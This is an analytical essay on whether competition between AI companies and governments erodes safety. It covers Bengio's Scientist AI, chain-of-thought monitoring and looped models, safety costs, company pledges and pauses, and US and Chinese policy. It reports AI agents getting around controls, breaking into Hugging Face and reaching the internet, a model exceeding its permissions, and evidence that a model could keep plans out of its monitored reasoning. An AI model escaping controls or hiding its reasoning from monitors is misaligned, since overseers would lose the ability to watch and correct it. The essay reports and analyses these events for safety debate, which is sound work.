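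A reasonable objection to the claim about intelligence is that today's language models get most of their knowledge by predicting text that people have written, which involves no actions. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to make it better at reasoning and carrying out tasks. Because the models are trained both ways, their success doesn't prove that agency makes them intelligent.

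Gwern's commercial forecast has held up much better than Karnofsky's. OpenAI sells a coding agent called Codex, and in September 2026 it introduced dots, which its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Both men wrote years before such products existed, so neither could have fitted his theory to the result.

This order is awkward for Harris's argument, though. Language models that only answered questions came first, and useful agents took several more years. The language models were easier to build, but they were probably also safer. Companies then moved on to agents, which were harder and riskier, because they were worth more to customers. Bryan and colleagues' model of project choice fits this better than the easiest-first claim, because in their model racing favours whichever project offers the most reward per year of work.

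It isn't clear that companies needed rivals to start building agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies build agents because their users want them, and a monopolist would want to please its customers too. Rivalry probably has more effect on how closely people supervise agents. A trading firm without competitors can wait a minute for a person to approve each trade, but a firm whose competitors have dropped that check will lose trades while it waits.

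### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a more ambitious kind of non-agent called Scientist AI. Scientist AI would explain the world and estimate how likely events are, without having any goals.

Current training methods may give AI systems goals by accident, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build such an AI. A model trained to imitate people may pick up human drives, and one rewarded for answers people like may learn to seek approval. LawZero would instead train its system to treat a sentence in a book as evidence that somebody made a claim, which may or may not be true.

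The system would also never receive a reward for what its answers cause. If it predicts that a bank will fail, for example, frightened customers might withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. A system that was rewarded whenever events proved it right could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions like this. LawZero would reward the system only for how well its hypotheses explain the evidence.

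In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument that this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system if certain conditions hold. To do serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in its training would push it to do that. However, real training might not meet those conditions, and the argument doesn't show that the system would be capable enough for anyone to want it.

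LawZero is still small. It started in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). LawZero has since raised the total to over $35 million. Anthropic took in about that much every nine hours in the first half of 2026. In July the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and test the main components of its system. In November Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building it.

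We cannot yet say that competition made companies reject the safer design, because they were already selling agents when Bengio proposed it and there was no finished design to reject. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio hopes to show that the method works and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-size version. A better test will come if LawZero gets a small version to work. If companies then agree that it works but refuse to pay for a full-size version because rivals would get ahead, that would be good evidence for the substantive reading.

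LawZero also wants Scientist AI to check what agents do and block anything too risky, so it could be useful without replacing them. Companies could then keep their most profitable products, but they would have to run two systems. Bengio thinks the checker must be at least as smart as the agent. If checking an action took as much computing as choosing it, the company's computing bill would double.

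### Reasoning that people can read

Reasoning models write out their steps in a "chain of thought" before they answer. A developer can read this text, or have another AI read it, to check whether the model is planning to cheat or break a rule. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* that companies adopted the method to make models more capable, and that its value for safety was a coincidence.

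A model could instead pass its intermediate reasoning back to itself as long lists of numbers, which nobody knows how to read. Alexander writes that developers can't yet train a model to do all its reasoning this way. Reasoning in words is easier to train because models learn from human writing, which contains many examples of people thinking aloud. So here too, the easier option came first and was the safer one.

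OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a small move toward AI that thinks without writing its reasoning down. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reports that part of Astra sends data through the same layers of the network several times before it writes anything. In Alexander's simplified example, a model with four layers runs the middle two three times, so it does eight layers' worth of processing between one word and the next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that Astra's total depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra therefore can't think for very long without writing something down.

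Looping saves money, which a company would want whether or not it had rivals. Kahn also mentions that hidden reasoning is harder for other companies to copy by distillation, a benefit that exists only because of competition. Preventing copying is unlikely to be the main motive, since OpenAI already hides most of its models' raw reasoning from customers and can still read it internally.

OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In one set of tests, researchers told models to follow odd rules in their chains of thought, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the rules 61% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control over its written reasoning might be able to keep a plan out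 of it.

Looping may not be responsible for the decline. OpenAI found that most of it came from Astra writing less, and that when Astra wrote at length, its reasoning was mostly as easy to monitor as before. The company is also "quite confident" that design changes didn't cause the increase in control. Outsiders can't easily check this, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in the answer. But if OpenAI is right, reasoning could become less readable because better models need to write down less, even if every company keeps the present design.

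Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra than about the example it sets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and called for an industry-wide standard. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are already discussing similar methods, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, citing The Information. If they decide they would rather not use looping, then adopt it anyway to match OpenAI's costs, that would be a clear case of rivalry pushing companies from a safer design to a less safe one.

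It is unclear how far a company would fall behind if it refused to follow its competitors in using looped models. Kahn cites studies in which looped models performed as well as ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing, which means an ordinary model needs two to ten times as much. Those figures overstate the extra computing needed for readable reasoning, since Astra uses some looping and still writes out much of its reasoning. Alexander asked an AI model to estimate how much ability a model gains when looping doubles its depth. The estimate was 0.03 of a generation, where one generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. An AI's guess is weak evidence, but it suggests that a company could refuse without falling far behind in ability.

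OpenAI researchers measured this tradeoff more directly in late 2025 and found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing overall. A company can therefore have readable reasoning without giving up ability if it accepts higher bills or slower answers.

### What safety has cost

Harris's argument depends on the safer option being harder. Where developers have measured the safety tax, it has sometimes been small. In early 2025 Anthropic tested a filter that blocks attempts to get help with dangerous weapons. It cut the success rate of a large set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. The model's refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and it needed about 24% more computing. By January 2026 Anthropic had redesigned the filter, reducing the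 extra computing to about 1%.

The Armstrong model assumes that the technology determines the cost of safety, but Anthropic's engineers greatly reduced the cost of this safeguard in a year. A racing company has a good reason to do this, because a cheaper safeguard gives less of an advantage to rivals that don't use it.

Other safety methods reduce a model's abilities more. In 2025 Tiansheng Huang and colleagues trained existing reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and found that the models became worse at reasoning. The loss was much larger when the training examples were short refusals than when they included some thinking about safety. A careless attempt could therefore make safety training seem to harm reasoning more than it has to.

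Safety training can also improve a product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but the result isn't surprising, since customers dislike needless refusals and don't want an agent to delete their files. Similarly, OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred answers from a model trained on human feedback to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

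A tax has to be fairly large before it changes a developer's choice. In the first example with two designs, a developer in a winner-take-all race gave up the safer design because it cut the chance of finishing first from 50% to 25%. With the same safety figures, the developer would have kept the safer design if that chance had stayed above about 37%. A filter that uses 1% more computing is unlikely to reduce a company's chance of winning by that much.

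But a filter is a precaution that a company adds to a system it was already building, so its cost is weak evidence of what building something different would cost. Nobody has trained a Scientist AI large enough to compare with a leading agent. Some added precautions are also expensive. OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools, and says this has a "significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

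## How AI companies have behaved under competition

An AI company that fears its rivals might test a model for less time, release it sooner, or loosen the rules it set for itself. Company documents show what frontier developers promised, and press reports, often citing unnamed staff, give some idea of what they did. The developers' reasons mostly have to be inferred, except where a company leader stated them.

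### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it to the general public, partly because it worried about its reputation. In January 2023 The New York Times, citing an internal presentation, reported that Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February, and Microsoft added one to its Bing search engine the next day. Bing's chatbot insulted and threatened some early users, and within two weeks Microsoft had limited how long people could talk to it.

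Anthropic finished a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining in *Core Views on AI Safety* that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By that reasoning, the release would no longer speed up the race much, so it wasn't obviously careless. ChatGPT probably affected when Google and Anthropic released their products, but it didn't make either company choose an easier technology, because both already had working chatbots.

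According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), OpenAI's founders thought a nonprofit was a more trustworthy place to build AGI than a commercial laboratory like Google's. OpenAI later decided that the safest course was to release AI early, so that people could get used to it and find its flaws. Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike knew the company well, but his remark doesn't mention rivals, and a company without competitors could also put products ahead of safety.

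### Shorter tests and weaker promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to check some new models for dangers. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said it took two months to discover some of its dangerous abilities. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation may well make tests that use standard questions more efficient, but it is less help in finding dangers nobody has thought to test for.

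Later that month OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which dangerous abilities it looks for and what safeguards they require. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It would still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

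This makes some sense, because somebody who can already get help with a weapon from one model gains little from a second. But if several companies adopt clauses like this, each promising only to be somewhat stricter than its least careful rival, one reckless company can lower the standards of all of them. The clause is only a permission, and doesn't show that OpenAI has used it. Still, it is very different from the company's 2018 charter, which warned of a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help.

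Anthropic promised more, so its retreat is easier to trace. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stronger safeguards at each level. Anthropic said when it announced the policy that the system would require the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. It also made a narrower promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

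In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, after tests suggested the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not fully defined ASL-4. Anthropic replied that it had revised its safety policy in October 2024 and that the 2023 version was out of date. The company had described the abilities that would put a model in ASL-4, but not the detailed warning tests it originally promised. This change is well documented, but the reason for it is unclear. Anthropic may have dropped the tests because a rival was close, or because nobody knew how to write them.

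In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

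In this case Kaplan, who helped make the decision, gave rivals as the reason for removing a precaution, arguing that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the rest race ahead. That is plausible if the others are close behind and less careful, but less plausible if they depend on the leader's discoveries, as Chinese companies partly do. A pledge that holds only when the company is well ahead also lapses in a close race, which is when the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the least caution.

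*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* also compares the pledge's history with Anthropic's valuation. The pledge was in force when investors valued the company at $4 billion and at $183 billion, but was gone when they valued it at $380 billion. As the article notes, this timing doesn't show that money caused the change. Kaplan's own explanation is much better evidence of the cause.

### OpenAI's pauses

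Competition does not always override caution. More than once in 2026, OpenAI stopped training a model that it could have sold.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Business Standard explained in September that OpenAI had given the agents fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure the most they could do. The agents got around the remaining controls and reached the internet. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, argues in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that OpenAI was desperate for quick progress on a test it saw as a milestone. He also thinks its interest in selling shares may have played a part. Newport is guessing at OpenAI's motives, and ordinary incompetence would explain the incident just as well.

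OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It also had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its own framework, and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. In September another internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. At the end of the month it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which according to Reuters had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

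These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that racing lowers caution, but they came after accidents that had embarrassed the company. David Sacks, quoted in NOWnews' *為何「AI三巨頭」要喊放緩發展？*, told AI companies to stop pretending they were slowing for purely altruistic reasons, since a destructive cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to enormous liability. Customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions, so a monopolist would probably have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra too.

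OpenAI says that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and some outside evidence supports this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, just before OpenAI shelved its own next model. Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's prospectus after it appeared in late October, judged that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI released version 6.2. OpenAI had released it by 26 November. On this one reviewer's judgement, the delay left Anthropic ahead for at least a month.

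### Asking everyone to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

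The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The letter is good evidence that people at every level felt the pressure. But senior signatories also had a reason to emphasise that pressure, because it makes their speed look unavoidable. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

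In June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if the company's global peers agreed and someone could enforce the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares days earlier. Tech Trenches called the suggestion a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival was bound to refuse.

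In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) made a fuller case for slowing down and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he wrote, AI had begun to advance much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought calls to slow down had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he wrote, an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

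The plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first. In that step, the company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits, which would need government support for legal reasons. The third is agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", an assurance that a company slowing down alone would not have.

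Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that letting outsiders watch a company is not the same as slowing it down. Anthropic promised the evaluators could publish without its editorial control. It could remove sensitive details, but said it would not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable. It is hard for outsiders to check why something was removed, as METR's heavily cut study of Anthropic's research speed showed in November.

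Jacob Coxon, the researcher in Infobae's title, had resigned from Anthropic a few days before the essay appeared. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Kim notes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon left before his stock options vested. Leaving cost him money, which makes his testimony more credible, although he could be sincere and still be wrong about the danger.

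Sam Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry should pace frontier AI development, and said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to his own proposal for a standards body that would test models before release. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, disagreed, telling a conference "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to competing AI companies, so it profits if they all speed up.

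OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards are good enough before crossing each new threshold. They complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they also rejected the idea of "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". If OpenAI's managers really believe that several companies can succeed, the two-firm examples suggest that they have less reason to neglect safety than Harris's racers do.

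The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal specifies neither who would check the numbers nor a penalty for breaking a limit. Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements such as step-by-step reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore shift the race to methods that the measure misses, which would not necessarily be safer.

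### Anthropic's delay

Amodei published his second essay on the same day as OpenAI's proposal. In it, he announced that Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would spend the time on security and alignment. Amodei argued that six weeks was substantial when leading American companies were only a few months apart.

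Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens who had moved earlier, mainly from teams that train and run its models. A hundred people are about 2% of the roughly 5,300 it employed at the end of September, but those moving included some of its senior technical leaders.

Part of this work helps Anthropic compete. The company built restricted computing clusters to make it harder for hackers to steal its models and methods, and it fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect its models and intellectual property from theft. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay. A leading company whose rivals copy its methods has a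 selfish reason to spend six weeks protecting them. The alignment work is harder to explain by self-interest, but Amodei did not say how the six weeks would be divided between security and alignment.

The second measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research are exempt. Amodei wants the law to set a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer, but he will not adopt the longer wait unilaterally.

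The mathematician Olle Häggström dismissed Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait for each new generation of Claude. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that nobody could stop AI after six more generations. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

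Häggström is generous to Amodei in assuming that research stops completely during each wait, since Anthropic can keep using its previous model. Suppose that model doubles the pace of research and the new one would triple it. In a 14-day wait, the company would do 28 days' worth of ordinary work instead of 42, and it could make up the missing 14 in less than five days once it started using the new model. A 90-day wait would set it back about 30 days. On these invented figures, Anthropic's rule would delay the sixth generation by about four weeks, and the longest of Amodei's proposed waits by about six months.

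The two-week wait might still be useful if evaluators spent it examining the new model, since a fault that the model passed on to its successors would be harder to find later. But evaluators may not learn enough in that time. The Financial Times's tester needed two months to find some of GPT-4's dangers.

AI companies released new models throughout the autumn. The table is based partly on Tech Trenches and two of Mowshowitz's weekly summaries, *AI #191* and *AI #196*.

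| 2026 | Slowed or held back | New models |
|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon (with restricted access) |
| October | Anthropic's prospectus discloses a delay of more than a month | Meta's Muse Wonder (out by October) |
| November | Anthropic moves its next pretraining run to January | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, Google's Gemini Neon (all out by 26 November) |

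Anthropic held back the general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse. But customers who wanted a better model than they had in August could get one from any of these companies. A delay to pretraining affects products months later, so any disadvantage it causes won't be visible until sometime in 2027.

### The race to the top

In his November essay, Amodei argues that competition can also make companies more careful, through a "Race to the Top" in which a careful company puts pressure on its rivals to be careful too. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Good practices also attract good staff, and Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

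After Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, other leading companies wrote their own. Altman accepted embedded evaluators within days of Amodei's first essay. But neither practice reduces a company's lead much. It is harder to see why a company would copy a precaution that puts it months behind, and Anthropic gave up its strongest promise because its competitors had not slowed down.

Amodei says the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. This tension goes back to Anthropic's founding. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described the company as convinced that it had to build advanced models to lead on safety.

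Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing on both safety and capability and drawing its rivals into both races. He thinks this might be worthwhile if Anthropic's standards were high enough to make superintelligence safe, but he considers them far too low. In his view, the company is therefore spreading inadequate precautions while bringing the danger closer. He also points to Amodei's concession that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. If so, Anthropic could influence its rivals from second place without pushing the frontier forward. Amodei answers that the influence would be weaker, though nobody has measured by how much.

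The two also disagree about what would happen if Anthropic dropped out. Amodei believes stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He wants the companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger. Scott Alexander has argued against this position.

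If Amodei is right that the risks depend mostly on how carefully developers work, a careful company does good by staying in the race. But if no company can build superintelligence safely with present methods, a careful developer would cause the same disaster as a careless one, and an extra competitor would mainly make it happen sooner.

### Restraint or convenience

Several critics suspect that the talk of slowing down was good for business. The economist Dean Baker asks in *The Big Whine* (2026) why executives who think their product might cause a catastrophe don't shut their companies. He says a fertiliser maker that discovered its product was a deadly carcinogen would not issue a warning and keep producing it. An editorial in Business Standard, *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), says it is hard to escape the impression of "performative virtue signalling", since Anthropic and OpenAI were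 both preparing huge share sales. Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, in Astral Codex Ten, disputes the accusation that AI executives invented the danger to sell shares. He points out that many experts with no stake in AI companies are just as worried. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, years before he had a company to promote. This evidence makes the accusation unlikely to be true, but it doesn't show that executives are willing to give anything up because of the danger.

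Anthropic's prospectus is useful evidence because a company can be sued for misleading investors. It listed training pauses among the company's risks and warned that they could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors, which suggests that slowing down isn't simply a way to attract investors. Mowshowitz thinks the document understates both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic won't limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own, apart from accepting evaluators. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company wanted investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admitted that its safety work might fall behind.

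A company's action is better evidence of restraint if it weakens the company's competitive position, outsiders can confirm it, and the company had no other good reason to take it. The next table shows how the main cases fare on these tests.

| Step | Evidence that it happened | Other reason to do it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | Public release dates | Criminals might misuse the model | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
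| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release plans and press reports | The model exceeded its permissions | A rival ahead for a month or more, in Mowshowitz's view |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | Its own statements | Protecting its secrets | None visible by early December |
| Anthropic waits 14 days to use new models | Its own statements | Little | Probably a few days per model |

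The Mythos delay is the most convincing example, though the figure for its cost comes from the man who ordered it, and Anthropic's sales more than doubled in the meantime. The pretraining delay is the hardest to judge. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. This slightly overstates the problem, because embedded evaluators are supposed to check whether the company keeps its commitments, and they could confirm when training starts. But they could not easily tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November without the delay.

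Anthropic's and OpenAI's restraint would be more convincing if they delayed models after a rival had overtaken them. OpenAI released its 6.2 models within two months of the shelved 6.1. So far both companies have accepted short delays, mostly after accidents or while they had strong products on sale, and both say they need common rules before they can do much more.

All of these steps concern when a company trains or releases a model, and none required it to build a different kind of AI. One of Anthropic's newer practices might require that. Mathur reports that the company now assesses whether major new methods are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. If Anthropic rejected a looped design like Astra's on those grounds and paid more for computing than its rivals, it would have chosen the harder and safer option despite the competition.

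## How governments have behaved

The common rules that Anthropic and OpenAI want would be binding only if governments imposed them. But a government that believes it is in Harris's race has a reason to refuse, because a rule that slows its own companies might help a foreign rival. The US government has often given this reason since 2025, though some of its decisions seem inconsistent with it.

### Washington's case for speed

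When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked an order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. In July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which recommended removing rules that hinder AI and suggested that agencies consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI funding. In December Trump signed an order that described the United States as racing its adversaries for supremacy and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

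The plan also supported research on controlling AI and government tests of frontier models for national security risks. The White House expected the country with the largest AI industry to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country in second place would still gain some benefits.

Military officials have been blunter about the trade-off. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the armed forces to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*.

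Hegseth's memo is direct evidence for the claim about caution, because a decision-maker accepted more risk in writing and gave speed as the reason. It is weaker evidence about the choice of technology, because Hegseth wasn't choosing between designs. Still, a department that wants models released in the last month will buy whatever developers have already built, which gives developers little reason to spend another year on a safer design.

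Trump rejected the calls for pacing in September 2026. He argued that slowing down would let China catch up and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* feature. This is almost exactly Harris's premise about the prize.

Trump still wanted some safeguards. On 29 September, he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Since the main American developers all made the same promises, none falls behind the others by keeping them. But a company that breaks them risks little beyond embarrassment, and nothing in the accord requires anyone to slow down.

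Rivalry with China may not be the main reason for any of this. Trump has opposed regulation in many industries where there is no race, and AI companies make a lot of money for American investors. After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in November, he cited wealth as a reason to limit AI rules, saying he was open to "reasonable" ones but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

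These motives are easiest to tell apart when they conflict, as they did in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government convinced that the winner takes everything would be unlikely to let its rival buy better chips. But supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, so they too could present their position as a way to win.

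### What Beijing is competing for

China's government criticized the American calls to slow down. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The TechRadar feature says Beijing saw the calls as part of a "Cold War playbook", but the statement it quotes from Guo doesn't include that phrase. He was responding to proposals including Amodei's essay, which warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. A Chinese official could easily read the essay as a plan to slow down once America's lead was safe.

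Guo objected to confrontation, and Beijing has been willing to support safeguards in general terms. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). A country gives up little by saying this, particularly if it is behind, since a slowdown by the leading country would help it catch up.

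China's domestic rules are better evidence, because they have delayed products. The search company Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT's release, but didn't open it to everyone until regulators approved it at the end of August. Rules that took effect that month require a security assessment and registration for public AI services that could influence public opinion. But the rules mostly govern the content chatbots produce, and they exempt systems not offered to the public, so a laboratory could build a dangerous model for its own use without breaking them.

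China's published targets are mostly about using AI widely. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, set a goal for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The council's "AI Plus" policy covers factories, farms, hospitals and local government. A country pursuing these goals can get most of the benefits even if another country reaches superintelligence first.

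Some evidence also suggests that China wants general AI. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, says AGI is its goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial superintelligence as the ultimate aim. Companies' ambitions aren't national policy, though Chinese leaders could fund a large secret project without mentioning it in their plans.

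On balance, the public record supports Scott Alexander's view that Beijing cares more about using AI in industry than about winning a decisive prize, but it doesn't show why. A government short of advanced chips might emphasise applications because it can't yet compete at the frontier, and might change its priorities once it has enough chips.

### Talks between the rivals

The US and Chinese governments began talking about AI in the same month that Trump rejected a slowdown, although a simple version of Harris's argument would predict that they would refuse to cooperate. 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report by China's state broadcaster, describes a first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York, led by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. Trump said on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according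 to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). His public remarks were therefore a poor guide to what his officials were doing.

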